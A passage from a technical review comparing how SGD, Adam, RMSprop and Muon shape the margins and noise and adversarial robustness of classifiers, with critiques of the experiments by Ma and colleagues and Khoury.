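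One dataset has the four vectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). The direction (19, 13, 11, 5) has the largest L2 margin, while (8, 8, 7, 1) is one of several directions with the largest L-infinity margin. The difference between them matters little here, since the L2 margin is 1.85 for the first and 1.80 for the second, and the L-infinity margin is 1 for both. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam settled closer to the direction with the largest L2 margin than full-batch Adam did, though the exact limit of single-example Adam depends on the data.

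Sign descent with momentum, by contrast, keeps the L-infinity margin for any batch size if the momentum is close enough to 1, as Baek and colleagues proved. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, found that momentum is essential for this, constructing a case in which sign-like methods without it fail as soon as an epoch contains more than one batch. With momentum, the margin comes close to the largest possible, and the gap shrinks with larger batches or stronger momentum.

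AdamW's weight decay also changes the tendency towards the L-infinity margin. It subtracts a small fraction of each weight at every step, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. According to Xie and Li (2024), if AdamW without ε converges, its endpoint satisfies the conditions for the lowest loss under a cap on the largest weight. In the 101-feature example, full-dataset AdamW with a decay setting of 0.01 would then push every weight to 100. But the gradients at that point are so small that a realistic ε changes the outcome. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the weights settle at about 9.8 for the strong feature and 1.08 for each weak one, which is almost exactly GD's direction. This takes a few hundred thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001, while Adam without decay needs 10³⁹ steps to get nearly as close.

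Muon has a problem similar to the ε problem. In its ideal form, it sets all non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix (the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions) to 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that ideal Muon maximizes the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights. If the only training example is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, GD learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while ideal Muon learns equal weights.

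Implementations of Muon divide the gradient by its length plus a small constant, then approximate the equalizing step by applying a polynomial five times. Wu and colleagues proved that this version ends up maximizing the same margin as GD in linear classification, because the polynomial is nearly proportional to its input when that input is tiny. But for logistic loss, their proof requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁹ when the added constant has its usual value of 10⁻⁷ and inputs have length 1. Practical training uses much larger learning rates, so the theorem doesn't establish which margin Muon maximizes there.

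### Deep networks and the learning-rate schedule

For networks trained without ε, the result depends on how fast the learning rate falls. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the L-infinity result to networks with smooth units, provided that the weight direction converges and the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). For three layers, the rate must fall faster than t^(−2/3), a schedule few people use.

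Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, then examined slower schedules, including a constant learning rate. They found that with three or more layers and a constant rate, Adam no longer maximizes any fixed margin. The cause is the memory in its denominator. With β₂ = 0.999, the root of v can shrink by at most 0.05% per step. If the gradients fall faster than that, Adam's steps get smaller, which slows the fall of the loss until it matches the rate that β₂ allows. By then, the large gradients from early training have set the relative sizes of the denominators, which no longer change. Adam then acts like GD with a separate fixed learning rate for each weight, much as AdaGrad does. It maximizes an L2 margin with a separate penalty for each weight, and the penalties depend on the starting weights. On a small linear network trained on the same two data points, changing only the starting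 weights changed the final direction continuously.

In their experiment, three-layer ReLU networks learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits in 1,024 images. With ε = 0, the learning-rate schedule t^(−0.7) gave the largest L-infinity margin, followed by t^(−0.5) and t^(−0.3), while t^(−0.1) and a constant rate gave the smallest. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and ordinary starting weights, the margins were similar through most of training. Late in training, the L-infinity margin fell and the L2 margin rose for the faster-decaying schedules, but the order of the L-infinity margins stayed the same until training ended, at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps.

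## Image and audio classifiers trained with SGD, Adam and RMSprop

In a linear model, one can directly measure how much weight each optimizer leaves on directions in which the data hardly vary. A deep network has no single weight vector to inspect, so researchers usually train the same network with several optimizers and compare their accuracy on perturbed inputs. Ma and colleagues did this on seven image datasets and found that SGD did better in almost every comparison. Earlier experiments by Khoury, which chose learning rates differently, found mostly small gaps and no consistently better optimizer under ordinary training.

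### Seven image datasets

The seven datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Caltech101 (photographs of objects in about a hundred categories) and Imagenette. Ma and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST. For the other five they used PreActResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Every network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), and the learning rate fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Each result is an average over three runs with different starting weights.

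Each optimizer's learning rate was chosen from a wide range for the highest accuracy on unmodified validation images. The selected rates were 0.05 to 0.3 for SGD, 0.0002 to 0.0005 for Adam and 0.0002 to 0.001 for RMSprop. SGD had no momentum, and none of the optimizers used weight decay. The only data augmentation was random horizontal flipping, which doesn't change the mix of frequencies in an image, and it was not used for MNIST or SVHN. The main runs also left out batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch, because it affects robustness by itself.

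The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Dataset and test | SGD | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, noise of variance 0.007 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attack of size 0.2 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity attack of size 1/255 | 53.9 | 50.6 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 59.8 | 61.1 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-100, noise of variance 0.007 | 41.3 | 24.9 | 29.5 |
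| CIFAR-100, L2 attack of size 0.2 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity attack of size 1/255 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| Imagenette, clean | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Imagenette, noise of variance 0.1 | 50.2 | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| Imagenette, L2 attack of size 1 | 44.1 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Imagenette, L-infinity attack of size 1/255 | 47.2 | 39.4 | 38.4 |

SGD had the lowest clean accuracy on six of the seven datasets, though never by more than about three points. Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain its lead on perturbed images. The size of that lead is hard to compare between datasets because Ma and colleagues chose the perturbation strengths for each dataset so that the gaps would fall in a similar range.

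On Caltech101, Adam was much less robust than RMSprop to noise but much more robust to an L2 attack. Under noise of variance 0.05, SGD kept 57.7%, RMSprop 51.3% and Adam 19.9%. Under an L2 attack of size 1, SGD kept 47.0%, Adam 44.5% and RMSprop 11.3%. The linear analysis uses sign descent to represent both adaptive methods, so it can't explain this reversal. One possible cause is the learning rate, since the rate chosen for RMSprop on this dataset was five times Adam's.

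The caption of the full results table describes SGD as the most robust method against all three kinds of perturbation on every dataset. The table has 63 combinations of dataset and perturbation if one counts only a network's first guess, and SGD is best in 59 of them. In the other four, at least one adaptive method does better:

| Test | SGD | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise of variance 0.01 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
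| SVHN, noise of variance 0.001 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Caltech101, noise of variance 0.01 | 68.1 | 58.3 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 attack of size 0.1 | 28.5 | 24.3 | 28.9 |

All four exceptions occur at the mildest perturbation, where accuracy still depends a lot on how well the network does on clean images. In each case, SGD started from a lower clean accuracy and lost slightly fewer points than either adaptive method.

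Small differences in accuracy under attack also mean little because each run was probably tested on only 1,000 images. Every attack accuracy in the table ends in 0, 3 or 7 at the second decimal, as the average of three such runs would. The noise results don't follow this pattern. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of images alone. The table also doesn't show how much the three runs differed.

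### Noise accuracy and attack accuracy

The Imagenette results provide a check on how closely the networks behave like linear classifiers, because a linear classifier that resists L2 attacks also resists noise. Suppose no change of length 0.5 can flip a linear classifier's answer on some input. Noise can then raise a given wrong class above the correct one only if the noise's component along one fixed direction exceeds 0.5. Noise of variance 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.22 in every direction, so this happens at most 1.3% of the time for each wrong class. Imagenette has nine wrong classes, so the answer stays the same at least 88.6% of the time.

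The SGD network classified 70.7% of images correctly under an L2 attack of size 0.5. A linear classifier with the same accuracy under this attack would classify at least 62.6% correctly under the noise, and the SGD network classified 67.2%. The Adam and RMSprop networks fell far short of the minimum for a linear classifier.

| Optimizer | Accuracy under L2 attack of size 0.5 | Minimum noise accuracy if the network were linear | Measured noise accuracy |
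|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 70.7 | 62.6 | 67.2 |
| Adam | 65.3 | 57.9 | 29.1 |
| RMSprop | 62.3 | 55.2 | 28.3 |

The attack accuracies are upper bounds, but the attack ensemble would have had to miss many harmful perturbations to account for a 29-point gap. A more likely reason is that the noise moves an image much further than the attack does. In an image with 10,000 pixel values, the noise has a length of about 22, compared with 0.5 for the attack. Over that distance, many of the network's units switch on or off, so it responds differently than it does near the clean image.

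Under this noise, the Adam-trained classifier's accuracy on Imagenette falls by 61 points, at least 29 points more than a linear classifier with the same attack accuracy could lose. The linear account correctly predicts the direction of the difference, but a fixed weight vector can't produce a drop this large.

### Batch normalization, momentum, audio and a transformer

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of the datasets with batch normalization switched on. SGD still came out ahead in most tests, but its lead over Adam changed a lot:

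| Test | SGD's lead without batch normalization | SGD's lead with it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise of variance 0.007 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attack of size 0.2 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100, noise of variance 0.007 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 attack of size 0.2 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Imagenette, noise of variance 0.1 | 32.5 | 13.4 |
| Imagenette, L2 attack of size 1 | 12.6 | 18.9 |

With batch normalization, SGD's lead under noise shrank by more than half on all three datasets, while its lead under L2 attack grew on two of them. Batch normalization also made most networks less robust. On CIFAR-100, it raised SGD's clean accuracy from 59.8% to 72.2% but cut its accuracy under the strongest noise from 41.3% to 19.2%. Most convolutional networks of this kind use batch normalization, so the very large noise gaps in the main runs, which left it out, partly reflect an unusual setup.

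The batch normalization table also contains some likely misprints. It lists a higher accuracy for SGD on slightly noisy SVHN images (95.81%) than on clean ones (94.16%). For the L-infinity attack of size 2/255 on Imagenette, all three values match those without batch normalization to two decimal places.

Adding momentum of 0.9 to SGD changed its results moderately. The learning rate stayed the same, so a steady gradient produced steps ten times as large. On Imagenette, accuracy under the L-infinity attack of size 1/255 rose from 47.2% to 56.4%, while on Caltech101 accuracy under the smallest L2 attack fell from 58.8% to 54.9%. The 9.2-point gain on Imagenette is larger than the 7.8-point gap between plain SGD and Adam on the same test, so a single setting can matter as much as the choice between SGD and Adam.

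The audio test used Speech Commands, a dataset of recorded spoken words. Clean accuracy was 85.1% for SGD, 85.5% for Adam and 84.7% for RMSprop. SGD's lead over Adam was under two points at all three noise levels and largest under the weakest L2 attack, where accuracy was 70.0% for SGD, 60.7% for Adam and 59.6% for RMSprop. This is weak evidence about tuned optimizers, because the setup lists a learning rate of 0.1 for all three, which is 200 to 500 times the rates that worked best for Adam on images. The paper is also inconsistent about the network, naming PreActResNet18 in the text and M5, a network designed for audio, in the table of settings.

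For a transformer (a network that relates all parts of its input to each other through attention), they took ViT-B/16, already trained on ImageNet, and fitted only its final classification layers to Imagenette. The results were close:

| Test on Imagenette | SGD | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Noise of variance 0.01 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Noise of variance 0.1 | 91.3 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
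| L2 attack of size 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

This test gives little evidence about how the optimizers train transformers. All three classifiers use the same frozen encoder, which its developers trained with Adam on a set of classes that includes Imagenette's ten. With this encoder, all three are far more accurate under noise than the SGD-trained convolutional network, which got 50.2% at variance 0.1. Pretraining and architecture matter more here than the optimizer used for the last layers.

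### Lipschitz bounds

A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that changing the input by any length changes the output by at most L times that length. For a linear model with one output, it equals the length of the weight vector. Ma and colleagues use it to extend the linear result to deep networks. They reason that if SGD finds shorter weight vectors in linear models, it should find networks with smaller Lipschitz constants.

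Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, but the product of the norms of its weight matrices is an upper bound. This is because multiplying by a matrix W stretches a change in the input by at most the norm of W, and a ReLU unit never increases a change. The bound can be very loose. If one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the opposite, the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together stretch any input by exactly 10.

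The next table lists the bounds alongside an average of each network's accuracy under noise, L2 attack and L-infinity attack.

| Dataset | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam | Bound, RMSprop | Robust accuracy, SGD | Robust accuracy, Adam | Robust accuracy, RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.8 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
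| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 55.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SVHN | 22.7 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| Caltech101 | 18.5 | 26.2 | 45.8 | 71.4 | 55.0 | 53.2 |
| Imagenette | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 67.6 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

(The averages for CIFAR-100 and Caltech101 count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The perturbation strengths also differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row make sense.)

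SGD has the smallest bound and the highest robust accuracy on all seven datasets. Between Adam and RMSprop, the optimizer with the smaller bound also has the higher robust accuracy on every dataset except SVHN and Imagenette.

The sizes of the differences in the bounds match the differences in robust accuracy much less well. On CIFAR-100, the bounds for Adam and RMSprop are only 3 to 4% above SGD's, yet their robust accuracy is 8 to 10 points lower. On SVHN, Adam's bound is 34% above SGD's, but its accuracy is only 3.5 points lower. On Caltech101, RMSprop's bound is 75% above Adam's, but their accuracies differ by less than two points.

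A deeper problem is that the bound ignores the margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the runner-up's, which an attack has to overcome. As with a linear classifier, doubling the weights in the last layer doubles the bound without changing any prediction, so two networks' bounds can differ just because one has larger weights. Dividing each network's margin by its Lipschitz constant would give a fairer comparison, but Ma and colleagues don't report margins.

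The bound also doesn't identify which input directions a network is sensitive to. Even if it matched robust accuracy perfectly, that would only support the idea that SGD networks are less sensitive overall. Testing whether adaptive methods put weight on high frequencies requires noise confined to particular frequencies.

### Khoury's experiments

Khoury trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer one on CIFAR-10 with five optimizers. For each optimizer, Khoury trained networks with many settings for 100 epochs, attacked them on 5,000 held-out images and kept the most robust setting. Khoury then trained a new network with that setting and attacked it on the full test set.

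The score is the average accuracy over attack sizes from zero to a maximum, so it lies between 0 and 1. A network that loses accuracy at small attack sizes gets a low score.

| Optimizer | MNIST, L-infinity | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | **0.49** | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | **0.06** | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
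| RMSprop | **0.33** | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| AdaGrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | **0.19** |

SGD or SGD with momentum is best in two of the four columns, and an adaptive method is best in the other two. Plain SGD comes last under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. Khoury considers only RMSprop's lead on MNIST notable. At an L-infinity attack size of 0.2, RMSprop still classified 22% of the images correctly, compared with 7% for Adam. The paper's conclusion that non-adaptive methods are consistently more robust relies partly on its adversarial training experiments, where SGD with or without momentum usually came first.

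The MNIST results partly agree with the linear theory, in which SGD finds solutions suited to resisting L2 attacks. But RMSprop did best under L-infinity attacks, which conflicts with Khoury's own linear counterexample, where the adaptive solution was much worse against L-infinity attacks as well as L2 attacks.

The paper reports only 20 test networks under ordinary training, one for each combination of optimizer, dataset and attack type, so the scores don't show how much results would vary between runs. On CIFAR-10, most of the differences in score are 0.02 or less.

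### Why the two studies disagree

The rule for selecting the learning rate is probably the most important difference. Ma and colleagues chose the learning rate with the best clean accuracy, as most practitioners would. Their procedure would have missed a learning rate that made Adam much more robust at slightly lower clean accuracy. Khoury's rule comes closer to measuring the best robustness each optimizer can reach. Both results can therefore be correct, because standard tuning may leave Adam networks less robust even if a search for robustness could find more robust ones.

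Tuning effort was also unequal in Khoury's study. On MNIST, SGD with momentum was tuned over 24 combinations of learning rate and momentum, plain SGD over eight learning rates, and the three adaptive methods over five each. The best of 24 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of five even if the optimizers are equally good. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate for the two SGD versions dropped whenever progress stalled, and the paper mentions no such schedule for the adaptive methods. Both differences favour SGD, so they can't explain why SGD did worse than in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

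Neither study tuned ε. Choi and colleagues had shown that tuning ε can close the gap in clean accuracy, and in linear models a large ε also removes most of the weight in weak directions. An obvious experiment would be to test whether tuning ε also closes the robustness gap in these networks.

Ma and colleagues trained without weight decay, which also affects the comparison. In a linear model, weight decay is the only thing that shrinks a weight with zero gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, SGD multiplies such a weight by 0.99995 each step, leaving 14% of it after 40,000 steps. AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay setting of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.999998 each step, leaving 92%. If networks behaved the same way, weight decay would help SGD more than AdamW, and runs without it would understate SGD's advantage. But this calculation covers only the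 shrinking and depends heavily on the settings.

The effects of learning rate and optimizer are also hard to separate. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) examined how much robustness pretrained image classifiers lose when they are trained further on a new dataset. They lost much less with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001 than with SGD at 0.001. With AdamW at 0.001, the networks forgot what they had learned in pretraining, and some didn't even fit the new data. Which optimizer preserves more robustness could thus depend on the learning rate used for AdamW.

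### Comparisons from 2026

Both studies are several years old, and apart from the ViT check, they trained small or medium-sized convolutional networks from scratch on small datasets. Two comparisons from 2026 partly update them.

*Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* compared SGD and Adam on handwritten digits (MNIST), tuberculosis in chest X-rays, lung outlines in chest X-rays and malaria parasites in blood smears. The noise it added to each test image inverted a random share of the pixels, so that a black pixel became white. On MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, inverting 5% or 10% of them changes an image by about as much as Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 or 0.1, the two larger noise levels that Ma and colleagues used there.

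SGD had lower error than Adam on all four tasks at every noise level, although the two were nearly equal on clean images. With the full training set, for example, average clean accuracy on digits was 99.29% for SGD and 99.24% for Adam.

The design gives some reason for caution. Each reported error is an average over an optimizer's ten best settings from a shared grid of six learning rates and ten momentum values. The grid includes two closely spaced learning rates, 0.01 and 0.016, where SGD does well, but none between 0.0001 and 0.001, where Ma and colleagues picked all of Adam's rates. The paper also argues for a theory that predicts 0.016 as the best learning rate for SGD, so the grid suits its own proposal. The noise results appear only as bars in a chart, and three of the four networks started from pretrained weights. Still, SGD's lead under noise on X-rays and blood smears extends the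 earlier finding beyond standard benchmarks.

The second comparison, in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, used a larger dataset, ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million training images. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer convolutional network for 100 epochs and a small vision transformer from scratch for 300 epochs. They compared SGD, Adam and Muon, searching for each optimizer's settings with the same procedure, and tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. On both architectures, the network trained with Muon was the most accurate on these images.

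Ruan and colleagues also trained language models, and Muon again did better than Adam on corrupted text. They left SGD out of that comparison because it doesn't train such models effectively.

Muon's result is hard to fit into the linear account. Muon equalizes its update across directions, so by the reasoning for sign descent it should put more weight on weak directions than SGD does and be more fragile. Yet Muon also did best under adversarial training. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), it reached 46.7% accuracy under a strong ensemble of attacks, compared with 44.1% for SGD and 42.5% for AdamW.

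Ruan and colleagues attribute Muon's advantage to larger margins. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer and found that the correct class had a larger margin over the others in Muon networks than in SGD or Adam networks at nearly every layer. They also proved that Muon has a larger margin than GD or Adam at the same training loss in a one-layer model whose inputs combine a component shared by several classes with one specific to each class. In that model the weaker components carry information about the class, so learning them faster makes the classifier more robust. In the linear problems where equalized steps hurt robustness, the weak directions contain no useful information.

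## Filtered images and noise confined to frequency bands

Ma and colleagues ran two experiments to connect the robustness gap with high image frequencies. In one, they removed frequencies from the training images and tested the resulting networks on ordinary images. In the other, they added noise to the test images in one frequency range at a time and compared networks trained with SGD, Adam and RMSprop. From both results, they argue that networks can classify images without the high frequencies, so training hardly constrains how they respond to them, and that adaptive methods produce networks that respond to them more strongly.

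### Removing frequencies from the training images

The two-dimensional cosine transform turns an image of d × d pixels into d² components. Ma and colleagues set some of these to zero, transformed the rest back into pixels and trained a network on the result. They left the test images unfiltered. An energy filter removed the weakest p% of the components in each image, and a frequency filter removed the highest frequencies, the same ones in every image. They applied both filters to all seven datasets, with p as high as 90.

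The filters differ, for example, on the three-pixel row (1, 0, 1), which has a brightness component of 1.15, a slope component of 0 and an alternation component of 0.82. Removing the weakest component leaves the row unchanged because the slope is already 0. Removing the highest frequency takes away the alternation and leaves (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), so the dark middle pixel disappears.

With both filters, accuracy on the original test images stayed high after more than half of the components were removed. The paper plots these results without listing the numbers. The blog post by Ma and colleagues describes the energy-filter curves as nearly flat up to 90%. The frequency-filter curves fall more noticeably at high p, especially on Imagenette and Caltech101, while accuracy on MNIST stays close to perfect.

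The accuracy axis in both plots starts near 80%, so no dataset lost much accuracy. But the plots must show top-five accuracy for CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, because top-one accuracy was well below 80% on both even without filtering. Top-five accuracy is lenient here, because a network that has lost the fine detail separating two similar classes can still list both among its five guesses.

Neither the description of the experiment nor the appendix on the filters specifies the optimizer, and each dataset has only one curve per filter. The results therefore show that some network can do without the high frequencies, but not whether networks trained with SGD and Adam can do so equally well.

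The appendix formulas also contain slips. The mask for the frequency filter keeps a component with wave numbers i and j if

i² + j² > (p/100) √2 d

which is the wrong way round, since it keeps the high frequencies. It also compares a squared distance with an unsquared one. Taken literally, with p = 50 and 32 × 32 pixels, it would delete the 22 lowest-frequency components out of 1,024 and keep everything else. The formulas for both filters also apply the forward transform a second time where they should apply its inverse. The text and the example images describe the intended operation, so these are probably errors in the write-up and not in the experiment.

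The meaning of p is less clear for the frequency filter. The paper describes it as the percentage of high-frequency components removed, but the formula sets a cutoff based on distance from the lowest frequency. If the code used a corrected version of that cutoff, p = 10, 50 and 90 would remove about 1%, 58% and 98% of the components in a 32 × 32 image.

### What "irrelevant" means

Ma and colleagues use "irrelevant" in two senses. In their linear problem, an irrelevant frequency has zero variance in the data and no influence on the correct output. In photographs, it is a frequency that one can remove from the training images with little loss of accuracy. The first sense implies the second, but not the reverse, since a removable frequency may still carry information about the label that is also available elsewhere.

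Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and each image has two components. The low-frequency component is y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The high-frequency component is built the same way with its own noise, then divided by 10, so its variance is a hundredth of the low component's. A classifier that uses only the low component is right 97.7% of the time. The best classifier gives the high component ten times the weight of the low one and is right 99.8% of the time. Removing the high component from the training images therefore lowers accuracy by about two points, which would look negligible in the plots above, even though the high component alone also classifies 97.7% of the images correctly.

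Other work suggests that high frequencies in real images may be informative in this way. Ma and colleagues take their grouping of frequencies from a 2020 paper by Haohan Wang and colleagues titled "High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks." Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. If high frequencies contain such features, a network trained on unfiltered images may benefit from putting weight on those frequencies, even though another network could manage without them.

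The energy filter's flat curves are weaker evidence than they appear. The filter removes different components from each image, so a frequency missing from one image may remain in another. The filtered dataset can still vary along every frequency, and the training loss still depends on all the weights. Only the frequency filter creates directions in which the training images don't vary at all, as in the three-frequency regression. Its curves also fall more than the energy filter's.

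### Adding noise to one band at a time

The band experiment uses networks trained on unfiltered images and asks which frequencies disturb them. Ma and colleagues built the noise as follows:

1. Rank the d² components by their distance from the lowest frequency, which is √(i² + j²) for wave numbers i and j.
2. Cut the ranking into ten bands with equal numbers of components. Band 0 holds the lowest frequencies and band 9 the highest.
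3. Draw an independent Gaussian number for every component, all with the same variance σ².
4. Set the numbers outside the chosen band to zero and apply the inverse transform, which gives a noise pattern in pixels.
5. Add the pattern to a test image and classify the result.

They repeated this with ten noise draws per test image and subtracted the average accuracy on the noisy images from the accuracy on clean images. They did this for three networks per optimizer, each with different starting weights.

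Each band has the same number of components, so the noise has the same typical length in every band, and a larger drop in one band reflects the network's sensitivity rather than stronger noise. The paper calls the lengths identical, but individual draws vary by several percent. The ten noise patterns add up to ordinary whole-spectrum noise of variance σ², and each contributes a tenth of that variance to the pixels. The experiment's description doesn't give a value for σ².

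Giving each band the same number of components also makes the lowest band quite wide. In a 32 × 32 image, the wave numbers run from 0 to 31 in each direction, so the highest possible distance from zero frequency is about 44. Band 0 contains every component up to a distance of about 11, which includes nearly all the broad shapes in a photograph. Bands 5 to 7 cover distances from about 25 to 32.

### Results by band

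Ma and colleagues reasoned that if high frequencies explain the robustness gap, noise in the relevant frequencies should hurt all networks about equally, while noise in the irrelevant ones should hurt the less robust networks more. The results fit this prediction. Noise in band 0 reduced accuracy by similar amounts for SGD, Adam and RMSprop. As the noise moved to higher bands, its effect on SGD networks quickly fell to zero. Adam and RMSprop networks still lost accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 they were especially vulnerable in bands 5 to 7.

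The axis of the CIFAR-100 plot in Ma and colleagues' conference slides runs to 12 percentage points, so the largest drops were probably about that size. The blog post describes SGD as falling most steeply in the same plot, which contradicts the paper and is almost certainly a mistake.

The pattern varied between datasets. Ma and colleagues expect this, because the frequencies that matter for handwritten digits may differ from those that matter for photographs of objects, and because larger images can contain more irrelevant frequencies. They say they aim only to show that irrelevant frequencies exist, not to identify exactly which ones are irrelevant in each dataset.

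On CIFAR-100, the paper singles out bands 5 to 7 rather than bands 8 and 9, where photographs have even less variance. The linear theory doesn't predict that the top bands should be the worst, because the size of the stray weight depends on how the sign steps line up with the unused direction, not simply on how low the variance is. It also doesn't predict which bands should be worst in a convolutional network.

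A flat curve for SGD also doesn't show that its networks ignore the high frequencies, because accuracy changes only when the noise is large enough to flip an answer. For example, a linear classifier might have a score of 1 on some image and a weight vector of length 3 in each of the ten bands. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in a single band changes the score by a root-mean-square 0.3 and flips the answer in about 0.04% of draws. The same noise in all ten bands changes the score by 0.95 and flips the answer in about 15% of draws.

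The change in loss would show such effects sooner, because it responds to every drop in confidence. The slides include a plot of this change for CIFAR-100. However, a network with larger outputs can have a larger loss for the same number of errors.

### Sensitivity and use

The band experiment measures how much a network's answers change when one adds noise to a frequency band. Ma and colleagues conclude from it that networks trained with adaptive methods "utilize the statistics in the irrelevant frequency", but that is a claim about how much the networks rely on what the images already contain in that band.

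A linear model's use of an input direction is easy to separate from its sensitivity to noise in that direction. If the images have standard deviation v along a direction with weight w, that direction typically contributes |w|v to the output, while noise of standard deviation σ along it typically changes the output by |w|σ. In the three-frequency regression, the alternating pattern never occurs in the data, so the sign descent model makes no use of it, but noise in that pattern still changes the model's output.

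Photographs come close to that case at their highest frequencies. Judging by the scales of the plots for CIFAR-100, the typical size of a component falls from about 15 for overall brightness to 0.02 or less at the highest frequencies. The strongest whole-spectrum noise in the CIFAR-100 tests had a variance of 0.007, or a standard deviation of 0.084 at every frequency. That is tiny next to the brightness component but at least four times the typical size of the highest-frequency components. The small size of these components also helps explain why networks trained on filtered images did well on the original ones. The original test images contained high frequencies that were absent from the training images, but in amounts too small to matter.

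The band results have two possible explanations. Adaptive methods may leave stray weight on frequencies that contribute nothing to the answer, as in the linear account. Or those frequencies may carry real but fragile information that networks trained with adaptive methods use and SGD-trained networks neglect. Vasudeva and colleagues give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. They found that Adam did better than SGD on six benchmark datasets in which a simple feature is misleading, and they attribute this to Adam learning a richer set of features.

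The two-component example shows how one could tell these explanations apart. The table compares three classifiers. The first uses only the low component, and the second uses both, with weights 1 and 10. The third has a weight of 10 on the high component, but that component is zero in every image, so the weight does not affect the classifier's output on them.

| Test images | Low component only | Both components used | Stray weight on an empty component |
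|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.7% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.2 on both components | 96.8% | 82.6% | 68.5% |
| High component removed | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| High component taken from an image of the other class | 97.7% | 50% | 97.7% |

Noise hurts both classifiers that have weight on the high component, so it can't show whether a classifier uses that component or only has stray weight on it. Removing the high component from the test images does show this, since the classifier that uses it loses two points of accuracy and the others lose none. The loss is small because the low component still gives the right answer most of the time. Replacing the high component with one from an image of the other class gives a much clearer result, because the two components then indicate different classes.

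A test of the networks removes one frequency band at a time from the test images and compares the accuracy drops by optimizer. If Adam networks lose more accuracy than SGD networks when bands 5 to 7 are missing, they use the content of those bands. If they lose no more than SGD networks do, but still lose more when noise is added, stray weight is the better explanation. However, a photograph without fine detail looks unlike anything in the training set, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. Comparing optimizers on the same filtered images only partly removes this problem. Swapping bands between images avoids some of it, because every band then contains natural content, though that content doesn't match the rest of the image.

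Another test would combine the two experiments of Ma and colleagues by training networks with each optimizer on images without high frequencies, then adding noise in the missing bands. If the Adam networks were still more sensitive to this noise than the SGD networks, the extra sensitivity would have to be stray, since the networks couldn't have learned to use information absent from their training images. The linear account predicts this result, because the filter turns low-variance directions into unused ones, where sign descent can still drift.

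Filtered images and band-limited noise also reveal reliance on low-variance directions only when those directions correspond to frequencies. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so making a broad patch slightly redder is also a low-variance change. That change falls in the lowest frequency band, along with the brightness patterns that every classifier needs, so an experiment organized by frequency can't separate the two. Measuring the dataset's variance along the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and adding noise along those, would cover such cases.

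### Other meanings of spectral bias

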